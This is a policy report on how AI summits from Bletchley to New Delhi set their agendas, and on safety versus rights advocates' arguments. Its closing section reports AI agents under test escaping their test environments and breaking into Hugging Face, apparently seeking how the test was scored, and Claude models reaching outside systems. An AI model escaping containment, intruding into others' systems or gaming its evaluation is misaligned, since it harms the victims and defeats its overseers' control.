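# AI safety advocates and rights advocates on what international AI summits should center

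## How AI summits set their agendas, and who contests them

Since November 2023, governments have held a series of international summits where ministers and heads of government meet AI companies, researchers and campaign groups to discuss how to govern AI. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, which the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) presented as a continuation of Bletchley. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South, as Nolan noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

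AI summits don't make law. Each has produced a non-binding declaration that governments can choose to sign, and some have also drawn promises from companies. Summits mostly offer attention, because presidents and chief executives spend a day or two discussing whatever the host puts on the agenda, and so people outside government argue hard over what it should include. Computer Weekly reported that more than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations signed an open letter calling the Bletchley summit a "missed opportunity" because it focused on speculative future risks over harms already happening. Fifteen months later, according to *France's AI Action Summit* from the Washington think tank CSIS, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", but for nearly the opposite reason.

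### The two groups

In this report, safety advocates are those who want summits to put catastrophic risk from frontier AI first. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as from a biological attack planned with AI help, or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's survival is called existential risk. Safety advocates include the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who coordinated the first International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both organizations as confirmed attendees at Bletchley.

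Rights advocates want summits to start from human rights and from the harms of AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and wrongful welfare decisions. These advocates include AI ethics scholars, human rights organisations and trade unions, which do quite different work. AI ethics scholars study how companies and agencies build AI systems and whom those systems fail. The AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both on the Bletchley list, do this kind of work. Human rights organisations start from treaties and the duties states owe to people. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights was on the list, but Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch were not, and neither were any trade unions. A host can therefore invite several ethics researchers and still leave out most of the human rights movement.

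Some people belong to both groups. The labels describe only what people want a summit to put first, not every danger they take seriously, and many people decline to choose. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI chaired a discussion at Bletchley that ended with a call to address existing as well as emerging risks. Its summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) puts loss of control and wider societal harms in the same sentence.

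### How a host decides what a summit centers

Host governments run the summits, not safety or rights advocates, and their first tool for setting the agenda is the title. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit, and India an AI Impact Summit. CSIS interpreted the French change as a shift from safety to AI adoption. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they chose the plain "Geneva AI Summit" to fit ideals of inclusivity and neutrality.

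Before Bletchley, the British organisers explained the summit's scope in an introduction to the event, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They chose two categories of risk, misuse (such as AI help with biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control. They also named misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, wrote that they did not mean to minimise them, and referred them to existing international processes and national governments. They reasoned that the OECD, the Council of Europe and others were already working on those problems, so a new meeting should address the risks those bodies had not taken up. This is a reasonable argument for dividing the work, but the division treats the two sets of risks equally only if the other forums can get similar attention from heads of government, and the introduction offers no evidence that they could.

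Definitions can also narrow a summit's scope. In July 2023 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" a "moving-target term" that shuts existing models out of governance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He had grounds for this, because an industry body had just defined frontier models as those that *exceed* the most advanced existing ones, which on a literal reading exempts everything on the market. The British organisers wrote "match or exceed", so Bletchley's scope included the leading models of the day but mostly left out ordinary hiring and benefits algorithms.

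The first day of the Bletchley summit had eight roundtables, four of them on risks. Three of those four dealt with misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control. Rights came under the fourth, which covered elections, bias, crime and global inequality. The loss-of-control group, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that the models of 2023 posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future systems. The societal group, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, reported "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality" from AI already known. In its statement as chair, the UK government recorded "substantive discussion" of wider societal effects, but said participants recognised misuse, loss of control and capability leaps as "particularly pressing".

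The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists five themes for the Paris summit: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been the focus of the whole Bletchley summit, now fell mainly under one of these themes. A member of the steering committee confirmed in the Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* that France chose to leave the earlier safety focus behind. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes how India went further toward development, under the slogan "People, Planet and Progress".

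Places were scarcest at the Bletchley summit, which the organisers limited to around 100 participants. Matt Clifford, who prepared it for the prime minister, wrote in a post quoted by DIGIT that this meant "very tough choices about invitations". Inviting another union leader meant leaving out a professor or chief executive. Paris had more than 1,000 participants, so places were much less scarce, though someone in a hall of a thousand presumably has less influence than someone at a table of thirty.

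Much of the chance to influence a summit comes before it opens. France and India, the co-chairs in Paris, had a working group on governance that met for seven months and included 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, by Singh and Verdier's count in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The declaration is largely finished before delegates arrive, so campaigners who first object during the summit week are objecting to a closed text. EU governments had all approved the Paris text by the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the opening, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). A draft of the New Delhi text, in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has its opening lines already in final form and a blank for the number of countries.

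Company pledges are limited by what companies will agree to, and a host has only enough leverage to press for some of what it wants. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met leaders of firms including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The resulting statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), covered testing of AI models. China had signed the summit's declaration but was not in the smaller group. In Seoul, companies made further promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

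A summit's many side events tend to take up topics the main programme has dropped. In 2023, an "AI Fringe" at the British Library discussed, among other things, how AI affects underrepresented communities, as Neff described in a diary of the week. In 2025, discussion of loss of control moved to the side events. Paris had around 100 of them over about ten days, and CSIS found that safety was still actively discussed at them while leaders on the main stage talked about investment.

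So one subject can crowd out another in the title, in the leaders' sessions and, at a small summit, in the guest list, but hardly in the side events. The declaration has room for extra sentences, but adding language for one agenda can lose a government's signature even when nothing is cut from the other. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris declaration. The United States reportedly disliked its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, and a British spokesperson complained that it contained too little on national security.

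### What the four declarations contain

The wording in the table comes from official copies of the four declarations: the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023); the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which also includes a longer statement by ministers; the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris statement (2025); and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

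| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | February 2026 (declaration dated 18–19 February) |
| **Host** | United Kingdom | South Korea and United Kingdom | France, with India as co-chair | India |
| **Official title** | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| **Main themes** | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Public service AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Skills, social empowerment, trust, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, growth |
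| **On catastrophic risk** | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Ministers: "severe risks", including weapons and systems that "evade human oversight". Leaders: no such wording | None; the text commends Bletchley and Seoul and names risks to "information integrity" | None; the nearest phrase is "security in AI systems" |
| **On human rights** | "protection of human rights", fairness and accountability among the issues to address | Leaders: "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights" | AI should be "human rights based"; also "human rights law" | None |
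| **Signatories** | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund (IFAD) on the embassy's list |
| **Major states that did not sign** | Russia, South Africa | China, Brazil, Russia; India signed only the ministers' text | United States, United Kingdom, Russia, Saudi Arabia | South Africa, Nigeria, Türkiye |

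The Bletchley text lists human rights, fairness and accountability alongside privacy, bias mitigation and several other issues. The signatories called all of these "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them, but set out no work programme for them. The two items on their agenda for joint work, a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies to match, both concern frontier AI. They also promised to support a network of research on frontier AI safety. I think someone who holds that Bletchley included rights and someone who holds that it sidelined them could both quote the document accurately.

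The ministers in Seoul dropped the word "catastrophic" but were more exact than their predecessors. They described severe risk as a model's ability to give meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or to escape human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds for such risks and have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists China as a participant, but China signed neither Seoul text.

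Published counts of the Paris signatories differ. CSIS gave 61, HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64, and the Canadian government's copy lists 60. Late additions may explain some of the difference. The Paris statement has the fullest rights vocabulary of the four, including gender equality and consumer protection as well as human rights law. But its concrete measures were a platform for public interest AI, work on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs, none of which monitors or enforces human rights. The copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) includes a note that the statement, like those of earlier summits, covers only civil uses of AI, which leaves out military AI.

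The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "human rights", so it is hard to explain as a gain for one agenda at the other's expense. Each of its seven pillars rests on something the text labels voluntary. It also drew the most signatures of any summit declaration, including those of the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. The total later reached 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

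The fifth summit in the series will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch reported in *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) that the United Arab Emirates will host a summit in 2028.

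## Why rights advocates object to summits centered on catastrophic risk

Rights advocates set out their case against the Bletchley summit in three documents over four days. The first was the open letter that more than 100 organisations sent to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, on 30 October 2023. Three groups coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. According to the TUC, the signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

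Amnesty and the unions were not at the summit, but some attendees made similar complaints. On 1 November, seven organisations and five individual researchers who attended signed the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* described them as 11 organisations. One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, works on extreme risks, so the complaints had at least some support from the safety side. The next day Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, made several of the same points in person to government leaders and company heads, in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023).

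The documents contain four complaints: talk of extinction distracts from real harms, the summit excluded the people AI affects most, companies were helping to shape their own rules, and the results depended on voluntary promises. People often reduce these to the first, but they are separate problems, and a host can fix one without fixing the others. A new theme, for example, does not by itself change who is invited.

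### Seats, rules and promises

The open letter's signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI. Industry was not in the majority, however. The UK government's attendee list includes 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 companies and related groups, though most of the 46 were universities, research institutes and think tanks.

The government could also point to its consultations. The technology secretary held a roundtable with civil society groups, and the government scheduled four official workshops before the summit with two learned societies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), a research institute (the Alan Turing Institute) and a trade association (techUK). People affected by AI, such as a warehouse worker dismissed by an algorithm, could put questions to the technology secretary on LinkedIn on 16 October. These arrangements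 seem to fall short of the equal seat at the table that the letter asked for.

Rights advocates object partly on grounds of fairness and partly on grounds of evidence. The attendees argued in their communique that AI safety is more than a scientific problem for the laboratory, because systems work inside institutions and affect particular people. They wanted evaluators to examine AI where people use it and to ask whether it is the right tool for the task. A benefits algorithm might do well in every laboratory test and still leave a family without money because the office running it has no working appeals process. People who have been through that know things a model evaluator doesn't. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended, told Scientific American that the main conversations also left out harms to data labelers, the workers who prepare the material used to train AI models.

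The open letter objects that the corporations building frontier systems "now seek to shape the rules". Kak told the leaders that the summit treated ever larger models as inevitable, while larger models need chips, cloud computing and data that a few firms control, such as Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On this view, a summit can make frontier models safer and still entrench the companies that own them. The centralization of power was also a leading concern in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, where 23.5% put it among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

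Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the readiness of so many companies to accept a risk-based approach "set off red flags", and that regulation should start from how to protect people. Her suspicion is understandable, but the companies' readiness is weak evidence for it, since a firm may sign a pledge either because it demands little or because the firm agrees with it. Some ideas raised at Bletchley would have demanded a great deal of firms. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that governments presume models dangerous until developers prove them safe, and another that governments test models early in training. Participants left both for later summits, which a critic of company influence could fairly cite as support.

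The complaint about voluntary commitments had the most support, and a safety advocate could accept it in full without giving up any concern about catastrophe. Kak welcomed the companies' agreement to test systems before release but called it "fragile" until lawmakers put it into national law. She also asked what would happen to systems already on sale. The communique's signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then to require independent testing at every stage, establish legal liability and redress, and let regulators impose sanctions. According to the UK government, multiple participants agreed that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that the companies' safety policies still lacked key detail and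 needed outside oversight.

### The distraction argument, step by step

The distraction argument is that attention to future catastrophe takes attention and resources from present harms. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Scientific American she worried that the summit's narrow focus "might distract" policymakers and companies from AI's existing effects on people's rights. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two AI ethics scholars, wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that corporate AI labs produce research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

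Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the argument from press articles and blog posts as two premises and a conclusion. Their opening premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they advocate self-regulation;
- it lets companies frame the debate around future risks;
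- it leads politicians to write laws for future systems.

The other premise is that talk of existential risk distracts from the harms of AI today if it has these effects. The conclusion is that it does distract from those harms.

They then asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. On investment, they thought it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the boom and the worry about existential risk. On executives, they noted that tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their own products, usually by playing down the risks. On legislation, they noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. They judged the distraction claim "largely unsupported" but accepted that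 some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may be urgent on one view of AI risk and useless on another. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wants summits to focus on catastrophic risk, though this doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound.

Their analysis is weakest on summits. They accept that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk but reply that this is normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. But habitat loss has its own UN convention with its own conferences. The comparison works only if the present harms of AI can also be addressed elsewhere, and the AI Now Institute observed in an essay on the New Delhi summit that the technology executives who come to AI summits ignore other global forums.

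The argument against centering a summit on catastrophic risk depends on heads of government having only a few hours a year for AI, spending most of those hours on catastrophic risk at such a summit, and not making up the lost time on present harms elsewhere. Governments would then do less about discrimination, surveillance or unfair dismissal.

The claims about leaders' time are plausible, and the balance of Bletchley's roundtables on risk is consistent with them. It is much harder to know whether leaders make up the time elsewhere and whether governments do less as a result. Some evidence suggests that governments may not do less. At Bletchley, they welcomed the Council of Europe's negotiations on a treaty covering AI, human rights and democracy, which were already under way. AI Now, one of the summit's sharpest critics, later wrote that its focus on existential risks "ended up spurring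 heated debate" about existing harms, though debate falls short of enforced law.

### What the Zurich experiments tested

The best-known test of the distraction argument concerns the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

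In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The two political scientists had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated statements about AI's effects. By the third experiment, they were separately rating whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

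People who had just read about extinction mostly did not rate immediate harms as less serious than the control group did, as they would have if the distraction argument held for the public. The existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment they also raised belief that AI could cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points, though the third gave only weak support for this. Across all groups in the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but rated the impact of the two as roughly equal.

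One result was weak evidence of distraction. In the May experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, the P value was 0.051. (A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) In the larger June experiment, the rating instead rose by 0.11 points, a change small enough to be chance. The May result explains why the paper's text is more carefully worded than its title. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction.

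Some readers have drawn a broader conclusion from the result. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Hoes had checked the common claim of distraction and that it "simply is not true". He has good grounds for saying so about the concern that members of the public state shortly after reading a few headlines. But rights advocates at Bletchley were mostly talking about governments. An essay in Noema lists regulators and AI researchers, as well as the public, among those whom talk of superintelligence could distract, and the Zurich experiments did not study the work of regulators or researchers.

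The ratings also differ from a summit because participants can give every risk a ten, while a summit has limited time and places. A minister who spends an hour on loss of control can't spend it on welfare algorithms. A study of the claim about governments would have to compare ministers' diaries, regulators' budgets and staffing, research grants and guest lists before and after a summit. The experiments are indirectly relevant, since politicians still have a reason to act on bias and job losses if their voters worry about them. When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

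### The safety side's reply

Safety advocates at Bletchley mostly answered that both sets of risks mattered. Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the declaration's references to human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and wrote that a focus on frontier AI "must not detract" from work on concrete harms to vulnerable communities. According to the British chair's summary, addressing frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with addressing existing ones, and participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency.

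This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks safety advocates don't care about discrimination, but a weaker one to anyone asking what governments will do next. The declaration's signatories resolved to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", but they set a specific agenda only for frontier AI. An article in The Conversation expressed hope that the rights language was an admission that the existential framing had been too narrow, but noted that nobody had settled how governments would rank the values in the text.

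Rights advocates also argued for dealing with present harms first. The open letter's signatories wrote that this would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and the communique's signatories argued that a society without the laws and institutions to handle today's problems will be unprepared for tomorrow's. The argument has considerable merit, because a regulator that can demand a company's records, pay independent testers and issue fines will need all of those powers for a frontier model too. But it will also need different expertise. An inspector who can find racial bias in a hiring tool does not necessarily know how to test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and a safety advocate will want someone to start learning that early.

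### What changed when the focus moved

The Paris summit tested the distraction argument, though only roughly, because other things also changed, including the American government. If talk of catastrophe had been the main thing keeping rights off the agenda, rights should have gained ground once France shifted the focus away from it.

In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI called the turn away from existential threats "a welcome shift" and approved of the declaration's attention to human rights, inclusivity and work. They still called the summit a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a shared approach to regulation and the United States and Britain had not signed the declaration.

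JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris summit that calls for safety regulation often come from large companies that stand to gain when rules keep competitors out. Tasioulas and colleagues noted that this was awkward for the critics of 2023, because it was close to the complaint rights advocates had made about Bletchley, but Vance was using it to argue for less regulation. They answered that anyone serious about fair markets would also have to enforce competition law against the same companies, and they doubted that the Trump administration would.

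*AI Summit* (2025), by the free-expression and human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, was harsher. ARTICLE 19 had signed the 2023 open letter and, on the day Bletchley opened, had called on Britain to roll back mass surveillance in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*. After Paris, it seemed to regret that governments had moved away from the Bletchley declaration, in which they had at least admitted "significant risks". It wrote that discussion of risks at Paris was "largely absent", and that leaders gave rights only token support while announcing investments, including €109 billion of private money for AI in France. It also objected that the summit had concentrated on private companies' use of AI and neglected its use by public bodies in welfare, migration and policing, where some of the gravest threats to rights arise. Finally, it made the familiar complaint that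 financial barriers and opaque invitations still kept civil society out.

Müller and Spielkamp direct AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies how automated systems affect people. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they welcomed both the summit's new attention to AI's environmental costs and Current AI, an initiative for AI in the public interest. But they thought the summit had mostly adopted the "bigger-is-better" outlook of large technology companies, and they dismissed the French government's Coalition for Sustainable AI because it contained no enforceable obligations.

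The objections in these verdicts are to weak commitments, company influence and restricted access, which were three of the four complaints about Bletchley. By then, investment had largely replaced catastrophic risk as the main topic. The distraction argument is therefore at best an incomplete account of summits. Attention to catastrophic risk can crowd rights out of a programme, as it did for much of the first day at Bletchley, but removing it doesn't by itself put rights on the programme.

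Rights groups also criticized the New Delhi summit. In Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices*, Erika Guevara Rosas, one of its senior directors, contrasted the summit's rhetoric with India's use of AI. Amnesty had earlier investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad and documented an automated system in the state of Telangana that excludes thousands of people from food, income and housing support. Guevara Rosas called the whole summit series "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections.

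In *India AI Summit* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business credited India with showing how AI could serve national development. But it found that job losses, exclusion from welfare, the treatment of workers in data supply chains and the health effects of data centres received little or no attention across more than 500 sessions. It wrote that speakers discussed responsible AI only in general terms, without addressing concrete duties such as impact assessments or remedies.

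There has been one attempt to test this sort of impression with data. The day before the New Delhi summit opened, Apar Gupta, founding director of India's Internet Freedom Foundation, published *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), an analysis of the summit's 793 public events. He found that government bodies had helped organise about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. From what he called a "rough keyword analysis", he reported that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" saturated the agenda, while "human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries.

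The organiser shares are useful because they show who was choosing the topics. The keyword analysis is weak evidence. Gupta gives no counts, does not explain his method, and draws his two sets of words from different places, counting growth words across the agenda but rights words in the plenary titles. It is also hard to tell from a title what speakers said in an hour-long session. Gupta lists no terms for catastrophic risk, so his analysis cannot show whether safety was any more prominent than rights. Counting every term across all 793 titles and descriptions would be more informative.

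Numbers like these also don't measure what the event meant to attendees. One researcher wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that the summit was really about policy and investment and could frustrate anyone who wanted a nuanced conversation. But the researcher also sat beside young people who recorded whole panels on their phones, and called the week a landmark for thousands of Indians who had come "to learn, and to hustle".

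About a month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute asked whether civil society should engage with the summits. It argued that the most effective campaigns against AI companies were national or local, such as disputes over data centres, and wondered whether the summits were "a distraction from more meaningful organising". It decided to take part on its own terms and planned a series of interviews with two partner organisations to challenge the summit's official themes.

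## Why safety advocates object to summits that move away from catastrophic risk

In a February 2025 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei said the Paris summit had missed its chance. He thanked France for bringing companies, researchers and policymakers together, but said three subjects needed more focus and urgency.

He wanted democracies to keep the lead in AI so that authoritarian states could not use it to dominate others militarily, and he thought summits should talk far more about who controls chips and the machines that make them. He also wanted fuller discussion of security risks, both the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the dangers of powerful systems acting on their own. Finally, he expected AI to disrupt work, perhaps more than anything before it. Only the security risks are catastrophic in the usual sense, and a union that signed the 2023 open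 letter could have supported his point about work.

Amodei saw the matter as urgent because of his timeline. He wrote that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", like a new state full of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. If the earlier dates were right, governments had one or two summits left to prepare. He asked them to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, to help measure dangerous capabilities with outside evaluators, and to track AI's effects on jobs. He wrote that all three subjects belonged at the top of the next summit's agenda.

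According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute called on countries not to sign the Paris declaration, which it considered extremely vague and unambitious. The Deccan Herald quoted the institute's co-founder, MIT physicist Max Tegmark, as calling ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, accused the summit of turning to boosterism and abandoning the caution of earlier meetings.

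Explaining Britain's refusal to sign, a spokesperson also complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, which seems to support this view. But in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, John Tasioulas attributed the refusal to Britain's alignment with the United States and its preference for less precautionary regulation. If he is right, Britain and the Future of Life Institute rejected the text for quite different reasons.

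### What companies had promised in Seoul

Safety advocates cared about the Paris agenda partly because the summit was the deadline for a set of company safety promises. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised that before the Paris summit it would publish a safety framework setting out when a severe risk from a model would become intolerable and how the company would keep the risk below that level. If a company could not keep the risk below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

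The companies followed through unevenly. Anthropic had published its policy in September 2023, well before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs only in the days around the Paris summit, when Elon Musk's xAI offered a draft. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, had published none. The companies chose their own thresholds, so two firms could both keep the promise while accepting very different levels of risk.

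A summit about safety would have been the obvious place to compare these documents and to ask why some companies had none. When the subject changed, safety advocates lost a chance to check earlier promises, as well as a title and programme that reflected their concerns.

### The argument for putting catastrophic risk first

Safety advocates start from the concern that a catastrophe could be irreversible. A government can repay a family whose benefits an algorithm wrongly stopped, though it can't undo everything the family went through. Nobody could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic to a comparable degree, and if people can no longer correct an AI system, they can't use the experience to write better rules. Governments would therefore have to act before the harm, on incomplete evidence. Some present harms are also irreversible, since a person wrongly deported or left without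 food may die, but a catastrophe would reach more people and might leave no working institutions afterwards.

AI capabilities move faster than diplomacy. In a 2026 essay, Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a full day to greet another tree. In four years, AI models had gone from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and he thought one or two more years of such progress would probably produce his "country of geniuses". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, likewise wrote that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up. The sixteen months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits support this argument, but they are also a reason to doubt summits, since a national regulator with legal powers can act in the meantime.

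Safety advocates argue that no single state can manage catastrophic risk from AI. A country can regulate the companies on its territory, but a model built elsewhere could still help someone attack its hospitals or design a pathogen. Slowing AI development raises the same difficulty. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations quoted that passage and called the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control.

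Finally, safety advocates argue that few other meetings bring the relevant states and companies together. Rights advocates value the summits for much the same reason, which is partly why the two groups compete over them. This argument was strong in February 2025 but became weaker in the autumn of 2026, when the UN Security Council and the French president both held meetings on frontier AI with company chiefs.

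### Company interests and speculative risks

An obvious objection is that Amodei runs a company with a large stake in the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial races make serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The question mattered in practice because that same month Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind wanted safety standards to develop from industry practice, alongside government oversight.

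Others distrusted the warnings. Anthropic called for a way to slow AI development days after confidentially filing to go public, and sceptics could read the call as business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were boarding a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage.

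The safety case does not depend on trusting Amodei. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to check his claims against the views of people who don't share it, and some of them are more alarmed than he is. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the company. Bengio has also rejected the laboratories' claim that competition traps them.

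Amodei's wish for democracies to lead is harder to separate from Anthropic's position, and it is in tension with the need for cooperation. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, described the Chinese government's hostile response. A summit host who adopted all three of Amodei's subjects would be asking China to help manage a shared danger while discussing how to keep China behind. Someone can accept the argument about catastrophic risk without sharing the wish for democracies to lead.

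Critics have also long called the risks speculative. In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group that studies internet policy, argued that most "AI doomers" had retreated from predicting extinction to predicting mass unemployment, while American unemployment was only 4.3%. A low unemployment rate is some evidence about the jobs forecast, but very little about whether people could lose control of a future system.

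In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face reconstructed the incident and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also taken part in an incident in May, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

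These incidents make one part of the safety argument much harder to dismiss. Agents escaped environments built to contain them and harmed a real organisation while developers were testing them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reported cases, so the problem isn't limited to one laboratory. The incidents do not show how likely a permanent loss of control is. METR, an evaluation group that investigated the July break-in, found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and people could still end the attack and reconstruct what had happened. The incidents also do not settle where governments should respond. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim, and a court or a national regulator can deal with a break-in without waiting for a summit.

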